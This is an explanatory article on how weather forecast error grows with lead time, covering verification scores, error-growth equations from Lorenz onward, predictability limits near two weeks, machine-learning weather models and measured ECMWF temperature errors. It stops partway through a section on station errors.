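# How weather forecast error grows from one to six days ahead, and what it does to models that use the forecasts

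## What a forecast's lead time and error are

A weather forecast is an estimate of the state of the atmosphere at a given future time. Most forecasts for the next week or two come from numerical weather prediction (NWP). A computer starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, uses the laws of physics to calculate the state a few minutes later, and repeats this step until it reaches the end of the forecast. Some weather centres now also run machine-learning models trained on decades of past weather. Both kinds of forecast become less accurate the further ahead they go, mainly because small errors in the starting state grow.

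Much forecast output goes directly into downstream models, which use weather forecasts to predict something else. For example, the operator of a solar park can feed forecasts of sunlight and air temperature into a model that predicts the park's output in megawatts. If the weather forecast has too little cloud, the predicted power will be too high, even if the model describes the panels accurately.

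### From observations to a released forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives about 800 million observations a day. After quality control, about 60 million are available to its forecasting system, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys.

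Even that many observations leave gaps, and satellites measure radiation, from which temperature and humidity have to be inferred. The centre therefore starts with a short forecast from its previous cycle and adjusts it towards the new measurements while keeping to the physical laws, a method called four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var). The result is the analysis, the best estimate of the atmosphere's state at a given moment. ECMWF's analysis has a grid spacing of about 9 km and 137 vertical levels. *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper on forecasting directly from observations, describes how the centre's physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) and its machine-learning counterpart, the AIFS, both start from this analysis.

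A forecast "from midnight" is several hours old by the time anyone sees it. For the run that starts at 00:00 UTC (universal time), ECMWF accepts observations until 04:00. A second analysis of the same moment accepts them until 13:00. ECMWF notes that this one is more accurate, but it comes too late to start the forecast. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), which presents a benchmark for weather models, reports that a 15-day model run takes only about 52 minutes on 64 large computing nodes, and that the forecast is released 5.75 to 7 hours after its start time.

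### Two forecasts of one afternoon

A forecast's start time is the moment the analysis describes, and its valid time is the moment the forecast describes. The lead time is the interval between the two. The release time is when the user gets the data.

The table uses 12:00 UTC on Wednesday 17 June 2026 (14:00 in Berlin) as an example and applies ECMWF's May 2026 delivery schedule to its ensemble. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states or model versions, and its spread estimates the uncertainty. All times in the table are UTC.

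| | Day 1 forecast | Day 6 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | Tuesday 16 June, 12:00 | Thursday 11 June, 12:00 |
| Valid time | Wednesday 17 June, 12:00 | Wednesday 17 June, 12:00 |
| Lead time | 24 hours | 144 hours |
| Release | 16 June, 18:44 | 11 June, between 18:52 and 19:20 |
| Time left to act | 17 hours 16 minutes | about 137 hours |

The delay uses up more than a quarter of the day 1 lead time but only about 5% of the day 6 lead time. It also means that "tomorrow's forecast" is often not a day 1 forecast as verification statistics define it. Someone who must commit to a plan at 09:00 on 16 June cannot wait for the run that starts at noon. The newest ensemble forecast available then is that morning's 00:00 run, which has a lead time of 36 hours, so a published 24-hour error will usually be too low for that user.

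ECMWF's product list, *Atmospheric model Ensemble 15-day forecast*, gives hourly values up to 90 hours ahead, three-hourly values from there to 144 hours and six-hourly values beyond. For quantities that build up over time, such as rainfall, the valid time marks the end of the period, according to ECMWF's *Form of Output*. Sunlight reaching the ground also builds up over time, so its last interval before noon on 17 June covers 11:00 to 12:00 in the day 1 forecast and 09:00 to 12:00 in the day 6 forecast. A solar model that treats the two values as the same input will have an error unrelated to the weather.

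Successive forecasts for the same time can differ a lot. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth* shows six forecasts for 00:00 UTC on 24 October 2022, with lead times from 156 down to 96 hours. All six had a low near Ireland and a high over central Europe. The earliest also had gales over southern and northwestern France, but the circulation was weaker in the next two. At that range, the broad pattern was worth using, but not the detail of gales over France.

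### Measures of error and the baselines

To measure error, forecasters collect many past forecasts with the same lead time and pair each predicted value p with the observed value o. The bias is the average of p − o. A forecast that is 2 °C too warm every day has a bias of 2 °C, while one that alternates daily between 2 °C too warm and 2 °C too cold has a bias of zero. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average of (p − o)², which is 2 °C for both forecasts. Because the errors are squared, one error of 6 °C counts as much as nine errors of 2 °C. The mean absolute error, the average of |p − o|, gives large errors less weight.

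Correlation instead measures whether forecast and observation rise and fall together. Plain correlation can make a poor forecast look good, because any forecast with a warm July and a cold January will correlate well with the weather. ECMWF (2015), in its user guide for forecasters, therefore recommends first subtracting the climatology c, the long-term average for that place and time of year. The anomaly correlation is the correlation between the resulting anomalies, p − c and o − c, across a map or over a series of dates. It ranges from −1 to +1, and ECMWF regards 0.6 as the level below which the forecast positions of highs, lows and fronts stop being useful.

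Forecasts that give a range of outcomes need another measure. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F(x), the probability of a value of x or less, with a step function H(x) that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

The score is in the variable's units, and lower is better. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 18 °C and 22 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 20 °C. The two curves differ by 0.5 everywhere between 18 °C and 22 °C, so the score is 0.5² × 4 °C = 1 °C. A single-valued forecast scores its absolute error, so a forecast of 18 °C would have scored 2 °C. The CRPS thus puts single forecasts and ensembles on one scale.

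Forecasters compare these errors with those of a simple baseline, because an RMSE of 2 °C would be poor on a tropical island and excellent in a Siberian winter. One baseline, persistence, assumes that the weather at the start time will continue. Another, climatology, uses the long-term average as the forecast, or the long-term distribution when the measure is the CRPS. Rasp and colleagues compute their climatology from 1990 to 2019 for every grid point, day of the year and time of day, smoothing over a 61-day window. A skill score expresses the improvement over the baseline as a fraction. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, use 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's CRPS to that of climatology, which gives 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that only matches climatology.

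### The error identity

Bias, variability and correlation together fix the mean squared error (MSE), which is the square of the RMSE. The average square of any set of numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance. Applied to the errors p − o, whose average is the bias b, this gives

MSE = b² + variance of (p − o)

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation r times the two standard deviations, σₚ for the predictions and σₒ for the observations. Hence

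MSE = b² + σₚ² + σₒ² − 2 r σₚ σₒ

Subtracting the climatology from both p and o leaves p − o unchanged, so the identity also holds for anomalies. In that case, r is the anomaly correlation.

Now take an unbiased forecast whose anomalies are as large as the real ones, as those of a good physical model should be. With b = 0 and both standard deviations equal to σ, the identity shrinks to

RMSE = σ √(2(1 − r))

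Climatology used as a forecast always predicts an anomaly of zero, so σₚ = 0 and its RMSE is σ. A model forecast's RMSE stops growing when its correlation with the weather, r, has fallen to zero. Its RMSE is then √2 σ, 41% more than climatology's, and this level is called saturation. The forecast now resembles a realistic weather map for an unrelated day, and two unrelated days differ from each other more, on average, than either differs from the mean. The model's RMSE reaches climatology's well before saturation, when 2(1 − r) = 1, so r = 0.5.

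*An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) gives scores that are now out of date but can still be used to check the formula. For day 6 forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, roughly 5.5 km up and a standard measure of the large-scale flow, the standard deviation of the anomalies was 94 m and the RMSE was 53 m. The formula gives a correlation of 0.84, and the measured value was 0.83. For an older fixed system with an RMSE of 62 m, the formula and the measurement both give 0.78.

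The assumption of realistic variability matters because a forecaster can reduce the error by shrinking every predicted anomaly towards zero, which lowers σₚ. The identity gives the lowest error at σₚ = r σₒ. The RMSE is then σ√(1 − r²), which never exceeds climatology's.

| Anomaly correlation | RMSE relative to climatology, realistic anomalies | RMSE relative to climatology, best shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
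| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

With the best shrinkage, the MSE is lower than climatology's by a fraction r². Murphy and Epstein's *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* therefore treats the squared anomaly correlation as potential skill. A forecast reaches it only once its bias and exaggerated anomalies are gone. Shrinkage also flattens the forecast, so it predicts fewer storms and heatwaves than occur. A lower RMSE can therefore come from better information about the weather or merely from smoother maps, and it is impossible to tell which from the RMSE alone.

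Misplaced weather shows where the excess error comes from. A storm forecast in the wrong spot adds to the error twice, once where the model put it and once where it really was, which forecasters call the double penalty. For a regular wave of the right size, a shift of one-sixth of a wavelength is enough to bring the correlation down to 0.5, at which point a flat forecast would have scored as well. (The 2015 user guide puts the limit at half a wavelength, which is too lenient for a wave of this kind.)

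The σ in the formula also changes with the season and from year to year. In the middle latitudes it peaks in winter, so the same correlation corresponds to a larger RMSE in January than in July. Thorpe and colleagues wrote their article because the anomaly correlation of ECMWF's forecasts had not risen for more than three years after 2009, so the forecasts seemed to have stopped improving. But the RMSE kept falling for most of that time. The atmosphere was unusually variable between mid-2009 and mid-2011, which raised the correlation early in that period and made the later years look flat.

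### What counts as the truth

Forecasters need an observed value to calculate any of the measures above. They commonly take it from a later analysis, which covers the globe on the same kind of grid as the forecast, or from instruments at weather stations. The two sources give different errors for the same forecast.

A physical model scored against its own analysis has zero error at lead time zero, because the forecast at that point is the analysis. Its true error is the error in the analysis, which is rarely zero. The model keeps some of this advantage for a while, because each new analysis starts from a short forecast by the same model and so shares some of its faults. Scoring the model against a different analysis removes the advantage. When Rasp and colleagues scored the IFS against ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis (a long series of past analyses made with one fixed system), the IFS already had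 an error at lead time zero. The gap between the two ways of scoring was widest at the shortest lead times, although part of it persisted for temperature near the ground.

Forecasts also differ from station measurements because a model value represents the average over a grid box, here about 9 km across, while a thermometer measures one spot in it, such as a frosty valley floor. This difference, called representativeness mismatch, would exist even if the forecast were perfect. Haiden and colleagues reduce it by interpolating between the four nearest grid points, correcting temperature for the height difference between the model's terrain and the real terrain, and excluding stations where that difference is 500 m or more. Some mismatch remains, especially for cloud cover.

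If the mismatch is independent of the forecast error, the square of the error measured at stations is the sum of their squares, so the mismatch adds much more to the measured error at short lead times than at long ones. If the mismatch is 1.5 °C, for example, a true forecast error of 1 °C is measured as √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.8 °C, nearly double, while a true error of 4 °C is measured as 4.3 °C. The measured error therefore starts higher than the true error and appears to grow more slowly in proportion.

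The choice between analyses and observations as the truth can change which model has the smallest error. For two-day forecasts of tropical winds about 1.5 km up, Haiden and colleagues found that ECMWF had the smallest overall error against observations, but not when each centre used its own analysis as the truth, partly because smoother analyses and forecasts lower the RMSE. For a solar park or a wind turbine, which occupies a small part of one grid box, the error against nearby instruments is usually more relevant.

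## Why forecast errors grow and where the growth stops

A weather forecast starts from an analysis that differs slightly from the real atmosphere. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, that difference would grow even in a perfect model. Real models also add new errors as they run, and those grow too.

Chaos here means that two nearly identical states of the atmosphere, following the same physical laws, eventually develop different weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) summarises how this happens in detailed physical models. A small error first grows in convection, the rising air that produces showers and thunderstorms. Gravity waves, the up-and-down oscillations of disturbed air, then carry it outwards. As wind and pressure readjust to the Earth's rotation, the error passes into the large highs and lows, where it keeps growing for days.

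New observations stop the error from building up from one forecast run to the next. Crisan and Ghil (2022) proved in *Asymptotic behavior of the forecast-assimilation process with unstable dynamics* that, under certain conditions, a steady flow of observations keeps two analysis cycles with different starting points within a bounded average distance of each other, even where the forecasts alone would drift apart without limit. Each forecast can therefore start from a fairly small error.

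### Lorenz's two curves

Forecast error comes partly from chaos and partly from the model. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz found a way to separate the two using forecasts that ECMWF had already made. *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) used the centre's global forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa surface for the 100 days from 1 December 1980 to 10 March 1981, with lead times of one to ten days.

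One curve shows the root mean square difference between forecasts and analyses for the same day, which contains all three kinds of error. The other shows the difference between two forecasts for the same day from runs that started a day apart. For example, two forecasts for Friday might come from runs that started on Wednesday and Thursday. On Thursday, the older run is a one-day forecast and the newer run is an analysis, so they differ by about one day's forecast error. After that, both runs follow the same equations, with the same faults, so any further growth in the difference comes from the model's own chaos.

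For errors of the same size, forecast error (the difference between a forecast and the analysis) grew roughly twice as fast as the difference between forecasts. Lorenz took this gap in growth rates as the most that a better model could gain. He then corrected the average and variability of the model's output and looked only at the Northern Hemisphere, where observations were denser. The gap shrank so much that a 25% cut in the growth of forecast error would have closed it.

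The method can overstate the model error. If a model's weather is less active than real weather, its forecasts diverge too slowly and the lower curve is too flat. Lorenz's correction steepened it slightly. The lower curve also begins with a difference as large as a one-day forecast error, so it doesn't show how the smaller errors in an analysis grow during the first day.

Based on the corrected Northern Hemisphere figures, a perfect model could have made ten-day forecasts as good as the seven-day forecasts of 1981, even with the same one-day error. Halving that error would have added about two more days.

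### Doubling times

Meteorologists often express the growth rate of small errors as a doubling time. Lorenz's 1965 model, which described the atmosphere with only 28 numbers, gave about four days. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues estimated five days after comparing the three global models then available. Joseph Smagorinsky got three days in 1969 from a model that had nine vertical levels and included moisture.

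The ECMWF data did not give a doubling time directly. The smallest difference in them, 25 m, took 3.5 days to double, but it was already large enough for its growth to have slowed. To estimate the rate for smaller errors, Lorenz assumed that the RMSE, E, follows

dE/dt = aE − bE²

Here a is the growth rate of small errors, and the second term slows the growth until it stops at E∞ = a/b. The ratio E/(E∞ − E) doubles at regular intervals. The differences took about five days to rise from one third to two thirds of E∞, so the ratio rose from 0.5 to 2, doubling once every 2.5 days. A fit to all the data gave a doubling time of 2.40 days. After the correction for average and variability it was 2.16 days, and for the Northern Hemisphere alone it was 1.85.

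The estimates roughly halved in 16 years as the models became more detailed, from five days in 1966 to three in 1969 and 2.40 in 1982. The 1982 paper's figure of 1.85 days is less comparable to the earlier estimates because it applies to the corrected model in one hemisphere in winter, when its weather is most active.

Lorenz warned against assuming that halving the starting error always adds another two or three days to the forecast range. Errors in squall lines and thunderstorms double within hours or less, and no regular network is likely to observe these features in detail worldwide. His earlier work suggested that within a day or so these errors would produce errors in the large-scale flow as large as those then caused by inadequate observations. The doubling times of two to three days therefore apply from about the second day, while the error is still well below saturation.

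### An equation for the whole curve

Lorenz's equation has no term for model error. Cecil Leith had proposed one with such a term in 1978, but its errors grew for ever. In 1987 Amnon Dalcher and Eugenia Kalnay combined the two ideas:

dV/dt = (αV + S)(1 − V/V∞)

- V is the mean squared error, in m² for the height of a pressure surface.
- t is the lead time in days, so dV/dt is the growth of V per day.
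- α is the rate at which a small error grows in proportion to its own size, per day.
- S is the error added at a constant rate, in m² per day. Dalcher and Kalnay attributed it to faults in the model.
- V∞ is the saturation level. For a single forecast with realistic variability, it is twice the climatological variance.

The first bracket drives the growth and the second slows it. While V is small, the second bracket is close to 1 and has little effect. As V approaches V∞, the second bracket falls to zero and the growth stops.

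Dalcher and Kalnay fitted the equation to ECMWF forecasts of 500 hPa height from 1980 and 1981. Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2025), in *Forecast error growth: A dynamic-stochastic model*, quote their values for the northern winter: α = 0.43 per day, S = 439 m² per day and V∞ = 11,076 m². For a forecast scored against its own analysis, V(0) = 0, and the solution is

V(t) = S(eᵏᵗ − 1) / (α + S eᵏᵗ/V∞), where k = α + S/V∞ = 0.47 per day

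| Lead time (days) | αV (m² per day) | 1 − V/V∞ | Growth of V (m² per day) | V (m²) | RMSE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 439 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 229 | 0.95 | 636 | 533 | 23 |
| 2 | 554 | 0.88 | 877 | 1,287 | 36 |
| 3 | 985 | 0.79 | 1,130 | 2,292 | 48 |
| 4 | 1,518 | 0.68 | 1,333 | 3,530 | 59 |
| 5 | 2,115 | 0.56 | 1,420 | 4,919 | 70 |
| 6 | 2,717 | 0.43 | 1,356 | 6,319 | 79 |

Until about day 1.7, the constant S contributes more than αV, and V rises almost in a straight line. After that, αV contributes more, so growth depends mainly on how large the error already is. This is the exponential phase, though with these values the growth is never purely exponential, because saturation already slows it by a fifth on day 3. V grows fastest just after day 5, and then the curve flattens. By day 10, V is at 90% of saturation.

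The phases are much harder to see in the RMSE. From day 1 to day 6, it rises by 13, 12, 12, 11 and 9 m on successive days, so its curve bends only slightly. A nearly straight RMSE curve is therefore not evidence against chaotic growth.

The level of a climatological forecast is half of V∞, and V passes it after 5.4 days. This agrees with Lorenz's finding for the winter of 1980–81 that a map close to climatology would have had a lower RMSE than ECMWF's six-day forecast. Forecasts have improved greatly since then, so the table shows the shape of the error growth but not the size of today's errors.

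### Why better forecasts can show faster growth

Forecast errors have shrunk since the 1980s, but they grow faster in proportion to their size. Crisan and Ghil cite Hannu Savijärvi's study of the main US medium-range model between 1988 and 1993. In those six years the model error and the analysis error nearly halved, while the growth parameters nearly doubled.

Bednář and Kantz (2024), in *Analysis of model error in forecast errors*, followed ECMWF's forecasts of 500 hPa height in the Northern Hemisphere from 1987 to 2011. They used an equation of the same form as Dalcher and Kalnay's, but for the RMSE:

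dE/dt = (λE + β)(1 − E/E∞)

Here λ is the growth rate of small errors and β is the constant term, in metres per day. Ten days of forecasts are too few to determine both well, because a fit that makes one too high makes the other too low. Bednář and Kantz therefore fixed λ at 0.35 per day. They took this value from *Recalculation of error growth models' parameters for the ECMWF forecast system* (Bednář, Raidl and Mikšovský, 2021), which estimated ECMWF's rate at between 0.32 and 0.41 per day. That paper compared ECMWF's error curves with those of a simple artificial atmosphere whose true growth rate could be calculated.

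With λ fixed, β fell from 5.6 m per day in 1987 to 3.4 m per day in 2011, which Bednář and Kantz interpret as a 40% reduction in model error. The starting error fell from about 16 m to 6 m. In their separate fit to the early growth of differences between forecasts, the growth rate rose over the years. They link this rise to finer resolution, which adds small features whose errors grow quickly.

The smaller starting error would have raised the proportional growth even without finer resolution. Dividing the equation by E gives a growth rate of (λ + β/E)(1 − E/E∞). When E is smaller, β/E is larger and the error is further from saturation, so the rate is higher. With E∞ set to 120 m, which is within the range that Bednář and colleagues estimated, the error at the start of a 1987 forecast grew by 9.7 m per day, or 61% of its size. The error at the start of a 2011 forecast grew by 5.2 m per day,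 or 87% of its size. The later forecasts were more accurate at every lead time, although their errors doubled faster.

A coarser model can forecast worse even though its small errors grow more slowly. In an artificial atmosphere with large, medium and small waves, Bednář and Kantz found that leaving out the small waves harmed forecasts more than the chaos those waves add. A forecast model with only the large waves reached a quarter of its saturation error in about one day. A model with all three took about five days from the same starting error.

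It is less clear what β (S in the older equation) represents. If it were only model error, it would be zero when both forecasts come from the same model, but in Bednář and Kantz's fits to such pairs it stayed at about 2.8 m per day throughout the 25 years. *Scale-dependent estimates of the growth of forecast uncertainties* (Žagar, Horvat and colleagues, 2017) mentions one explanation, that errors in the analysis grow unusually fast in the first day or two. Another is that β represents errors spreading up from features too small for the model to resolve.

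Bednář, Raidl and Mikšovský had proposed defining model error as the constant for forecasts against analyses minus the constant for pairs of forecasts. Model error defined this way fell by almost 80% between 1987 and 2011, from 2.8 to 0.6 m per day, so the 40% figure may understate how much the model improved.

### From the average to a single forecast

These curves describe averages over many forecasts. Two six-day forecasts from the same system can have very different errors, because some weather patterns are more stable than others. Bach, Crisan and Ghil add this variation to Dalcher and Kalnay's equation as a random term:

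dV = (αV + S)(1 − V/V∞) dt + σV dW

W is a continuous random walk, and σ sets the size of the random changes. Because the random term is proportional to V, large errors fluctuate more than small ones, and V can never become negative.

Fitting the equation to ECMWF's 50-member ensemble for January 2007 gave α = 0.61 per day, S = 110 m² per day and σ = 0.21 per square root of a day. The fit used 37,975 curves of mean squared difference over ten days, one for each of the 1,225 pairs of forecasts on each day of the month. With this σ, about two thirds of forecasts have an RMSE between 0.77 and 1.3 times the median after six days, provided the errors are still far from saturation. The range narrows as the errors approach saturation.

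The equation also gives a distribution for the time at which the error crosses a chosen threshold. The distribution is lopsided because some forecasts stay below the threshold for much longer than usual, and the real ensemble has the same shape. But the fitted equation underestimates the error on day 3, and its error starts to level off around day 9, when the real differences were still growing.

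Published growth rates look inconsistent partly because some describe the mean squared error (V) and others the RMSE (E). Since V = E², a small V grows at twice the rate of E. The table converts all the rates to the doubling time of a small RMSE, leaving out the constant term.

| Fit to 500 hPa height | Error measure | Growth rate per day | Doubling time of a small RMSE (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
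| Lorenz, Northern Hemisphere, winter 1980–81 | RMSE | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| Dalcher and Kalnay, winter, 1980–81 data | Mean squared error | 0.43 | 3.2 |
| Bednář and Kantz, Northern Hemisphere, 1987–2011 | RMSE | 0.35 (fixed) | 2.0 |
| Bach, Crisan and Ghil, pairs of forecasts, January 2007 | Mean squared error | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Bach, Crisan and Ghil, forecasts against reanalysis, January 2007 | Mean squared error | 0.50 | 2.8 |

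The remaining differences may come from the equations rather than the atmosphere. Lorenz's equation has no constant term, so its growth rate has to account for all the early growth. In Dalcher and Kalnay's fit, a large constant term, S, accounts for much of the early growth, so the growth rate, α, is lower.

### Small features saturate first

A single growth rate also leaves out large differences between weather features of different sizes. A thunderstorm lasts for hours and a large low for days, and forecasts of the thunderstorm lose skill sooner. Bach, Crisan and Ghil found a growth rate of 0.64 per day for waves that fit up to nine times around the globe and 0.79 per day for shorter ones. The saturation levels differed far more, at 8,305 m² for the long waves and 198 m² for the short ones. Short waves contribute so little to the 500 hPa height that a forecast can get them entirely wrong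 with hardly any effect on its score.

Žagar and colleagues measured error growth separately at each scale. They used ECMWF's ensemble forecasts from December 2014 and May 2015, and included winds as well as pressure, from the ground to about 30 km up. They used the ensemble spread in place of the true error, and multiplied the spread by √2 to make it comparable with the RMSE of a single forecast. They fitted a growth curve to each wavelength.

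Errors in features smaller than about 1,000 km already appeared saturated after two days. Errors at the largest scales grew to about nine times their starting value before saturating. Errors at the smallest scales grew to at most about double, because they were near saturation from the start.

Žagar and colleagues use the curves to estimate how far ahead forecasts are useful, setting the limit where the error reaches 60% of its saturation value. For a forecast with realistic variability, the RMSE as a fraction of saturation is √(1 − r), where r is the anomaly correlation, so 60% corresponds to r = 0.64. This is close to the anomaly correlation of 0.6 that ECMWF uses as its limit for a useful forecast.

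| Size of feature | Useful range, with error below 60% of saturation |
|---|---|
| Largest scales, several thousand km | About 7 days |
| About 1,000 km | 2–3 days |
| Below 400 km | None |

A looser limit of 99% of saturation gives much longer ranges, up to about four weeks for the largest scales, but the correlation by then is only 0.02, which is too low to be of practical use.

The results for small features are the least certain. ECMWF designs part of the ensemble's starting differences to grow quickly at large scales, and the small-scale differences may not match the real errors in the analysis. The ensemble was also coarser than today's. The order in which the scales saturate is more reliable than the exact number of days each takes.

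### The limit near two weeks

If small errors always grew at the same rate, forecasts would have no fixed limit. An error would grow as E₀e^(λt), so every tenfold cut in the starting error E₀ would extend the useful forecast by the same amount of time, or 6.6 days if λ = 0.35 per day.

Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, argue that the atmosphere behaves differently, because smaller errors belong to smaller and faster features. They assume that an error of size E grows at a rate of aE⁻ᵇ, which becomes infinite as E approaches zero. The error then follows

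E(t) = (E₀ᵇ + abt)^(1/b)

It reaches a tolerable maximum E_tol after (E_tolᵇ − E₀ᵇ)/(ab) days. Even with a perfect start, E₀ = 0, that is a finite time.

A fit to published experiments with the US global forecast model, with errors measured as a fraction of saturation, gave a = 0.1 and b = 0.63. With these values, the error in a forecast with a perfect start would saturate after 1/(0.1 × 0.63) = 15.9 days. With a starting error of 10% of saturation, it would saturate after 12.2 days. Cutting the starting error to 1% would delay saturation to 15.0 days, about three quarters of the possible gain, and cutting it to 0.1% would delay saturation to 15.7 days.

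The 15.9-day estimate comes from a single model, and Brisch and Kantz had to read the data points off a published graph. A computer model has a smallest scale, so its growth rate cannot become infinite. The estimate therefore depends on the real atmosphere continuing the same trend below that scale.

Bednář and Kantz's fits to pairs of ECMWF forecasts give a similar figure using a different method. With λ = 0.35 per day, β = 2.8 m per day and no starting error, the RMSE reaches 95% of saturation after 14.5 to 15.7 days, depending on which saturation level is used from the range of 96 to 133 m that Bednář and colleagues estimated. It reaches the level of climatology earlier, around day 9 or 10. This calculation sets a limit only if β represents errors spreading up from small scales. If β comes from some other fault in the forecasts, improvements could reduce it and delay saturation.

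Experiments with full weather models give similar results. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, ran ECMWF's model with a 9 km grid and a US model with a 3 km grid. They estimated that day-to-day forecasts in the middle latitudes are skilful up to about 10 days ahead, and found that cutting the starting uncertainty by 90% would add up to five days. Small features such as thunderstorms would gain much less. *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* describes a similar test with the ICON model on a 40 km grid. In 12 real cases, perfect starting data added four to five days, and cutting the starting uncertainty by 90% achieved nearly all of that gain.

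Both experiments assume a nearly perfect model, so they give an upper limit on how far better observations could extend forecasts. Earlier theoretical estimates of the limit of predictability, collected by Brisch and Kantz, ranged from 7 days in 1957 to about 14 in 1969, and more recent ones are near 15. These estimates are for the weather on a particular day, but weekly or monthly averages can remain predictable for longer.

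### Machine-learning models and the limit

The main evidence against a two-week limit comes from GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), researchers adjusted the starting states of past forecasts so that GraphCast's forecasts matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjusted forecasts remained skilful for at least 33 days. When a different weather model started from the same states, its forecasts improved significantly, but by less than GraphCast's.

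Forecasters could not use this method because it requires knowing the weather they are trying to predict. The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from some starting states. The smaller gain in the second model suggests that part of the adjustment compensated for GraphCast's own errors rather than bringing the starting state closer to the truth.

It is also doubtful whether such models can test the limit. The argument for a limit depends on very small errors growing very fast, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that the machine-learning models they tested lack this effect. In physical models, the smallest starting differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the machine-learning models, small differences grew at the same slow exponential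 rate as larger ones, so every reduction in the starting error gave more time before the error became large.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had an error growth rate about one-eighth of the true system's. A network trained on everything reproduced the fast growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

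They then tested Pangu-Weather, a Huawei model with four versions that use different time steps. With a 24-hour step, its forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days and small errors grew slowly. With a one-hour step, error growth was close to that of a physical model, but the forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour result is harder to interpret because the model has to run 24 times for each forecast day, which gives its own errors more chances to build up, and because at the smallest scales its forecasts ended up differing by more than real weather states do.

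These results can be reconciled with those of Bednář and Kantz, whose forecasts got worse when they left out the small waves, because the two kinds of model handle what is missing differently. Bednář and Kantz removed the small waves from the equations and put nothing in their place. A neural network trained on past weather can learn the average effect of small processes on large ones without calculating the small processes themselves. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is why machine-learning forecasts are so accurate. If they are right, a forecast of the large-scale flow may not have to fail as quickly as the rapid error growth in a detailed physical model suggests. That would be a reason to reconsider the two-week limit, although the 9.3 days Pangu-Weather achieved is still well within it.

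The missing butterfly effect matters much less for forecasts one to six days ahead, because today's starting errors are too large for the effect to add much. Chen and colleagues compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with four machine-learning ensembles in five-day forecasts starting on 26 June 2021. At scales of about 400 km, the differences between the physical ensemble's members were already saturated at the start. Three of the machine-learning ensembles, including ECMWF's own, began at a similar level. The fourth, NeuralGCM, began with differences less than a tenth as large, which should have grown to saturation but never did. At scales of 4,000 km and more, however, the differences grew at similar rates in all five ensembles after the first 12 hours.

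## Measured errors from one to six days ahead

Air temperature 2 metres above the ground is good for tracing how forecast error grows, because thousands of stations measure it and many downstream models use it. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (Mariya, 2026) gives the errors of ECMWF's main IFS forecast for runs that started at 00:00 UTC from 2019 to 2021. It measures them against ERA5 on a coarse global grid, with cells 5.625° across, or about 600 km at the equator.

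| Lead time (days) | RMSE (K) | Increase per day since the previous row (K) | Share of climatological variance | RMSE of persistence (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | – | 8% | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 10% | 2.34 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 13% | 2.62 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.18 | 26% | 2.90 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 0.26 | 51% | 3.06 |
| 10 | 2.42 | 0.22 | 98% | 3.20 |

The share of climatological variance is the forecast's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error of climatology, which has an RMSE of 2.45 K. At 100%, the forecast is no better than the long-term average, and the error stops growing at about 200%. Linear interpolation between the points gives an RMSE of about 1.06 K for day 4 and 1.5 K for day 6, or 19% and 37% of the climatological variance.

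The error in these temperature forecasts grows faster each day until about day 7 and reaches the level of climatology after about ten days. In the 1980–81 forecasts of 500 hPa height, the daily increase in RMSE shrank from the start. Those forecasts were much closer to saturation, and their error passed the level of climatology before day 6.

The curve also starts too high. The IFS forecast begins from ECMWF's operational analysis, which differs from ERA5, and its RMSE is already 0.56 K after six hours. If all of this is a constant disagreement between the two analyses, unrelated to the forecast error, subtracting its square from the squared RMSE leaves errors of 0.40, 0.53, 0.68 and 1.11 K at days 1, 2, 3 and 5. These errors double about every 2.7 days, consistent with the two to three days from most fits to 500 hPa height. Mariya suggests that such a mismatch may exist but did not test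 for it, so the agreement is only a plausibility check.

None of these values applies to a particular town. The large grid cells average out local errors, and much of the globe is ocean or tropics, where temperature varies little from day to day. The measured error also depends on which data are used as the truth. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) lists a day 1 error of 0.54 K for the IFS at a resolution of 1.5°. That is lower than 0.69 K even though the grid is finer, probably because the forecasts were compared with ECMWF's own analysis.

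### Errors at weather stations

Errors measured at stations are larger and grow proportionally more slowly. For the height of the 500 hPa surface, scored against analyses, the error comes almost entirely from the gradual loss of predictability. For temperature at stations, according to Magnusson, a scientist at ECMWF, the error also includes short-range forecast errors, biases and representativeness errors, which are present from the start.

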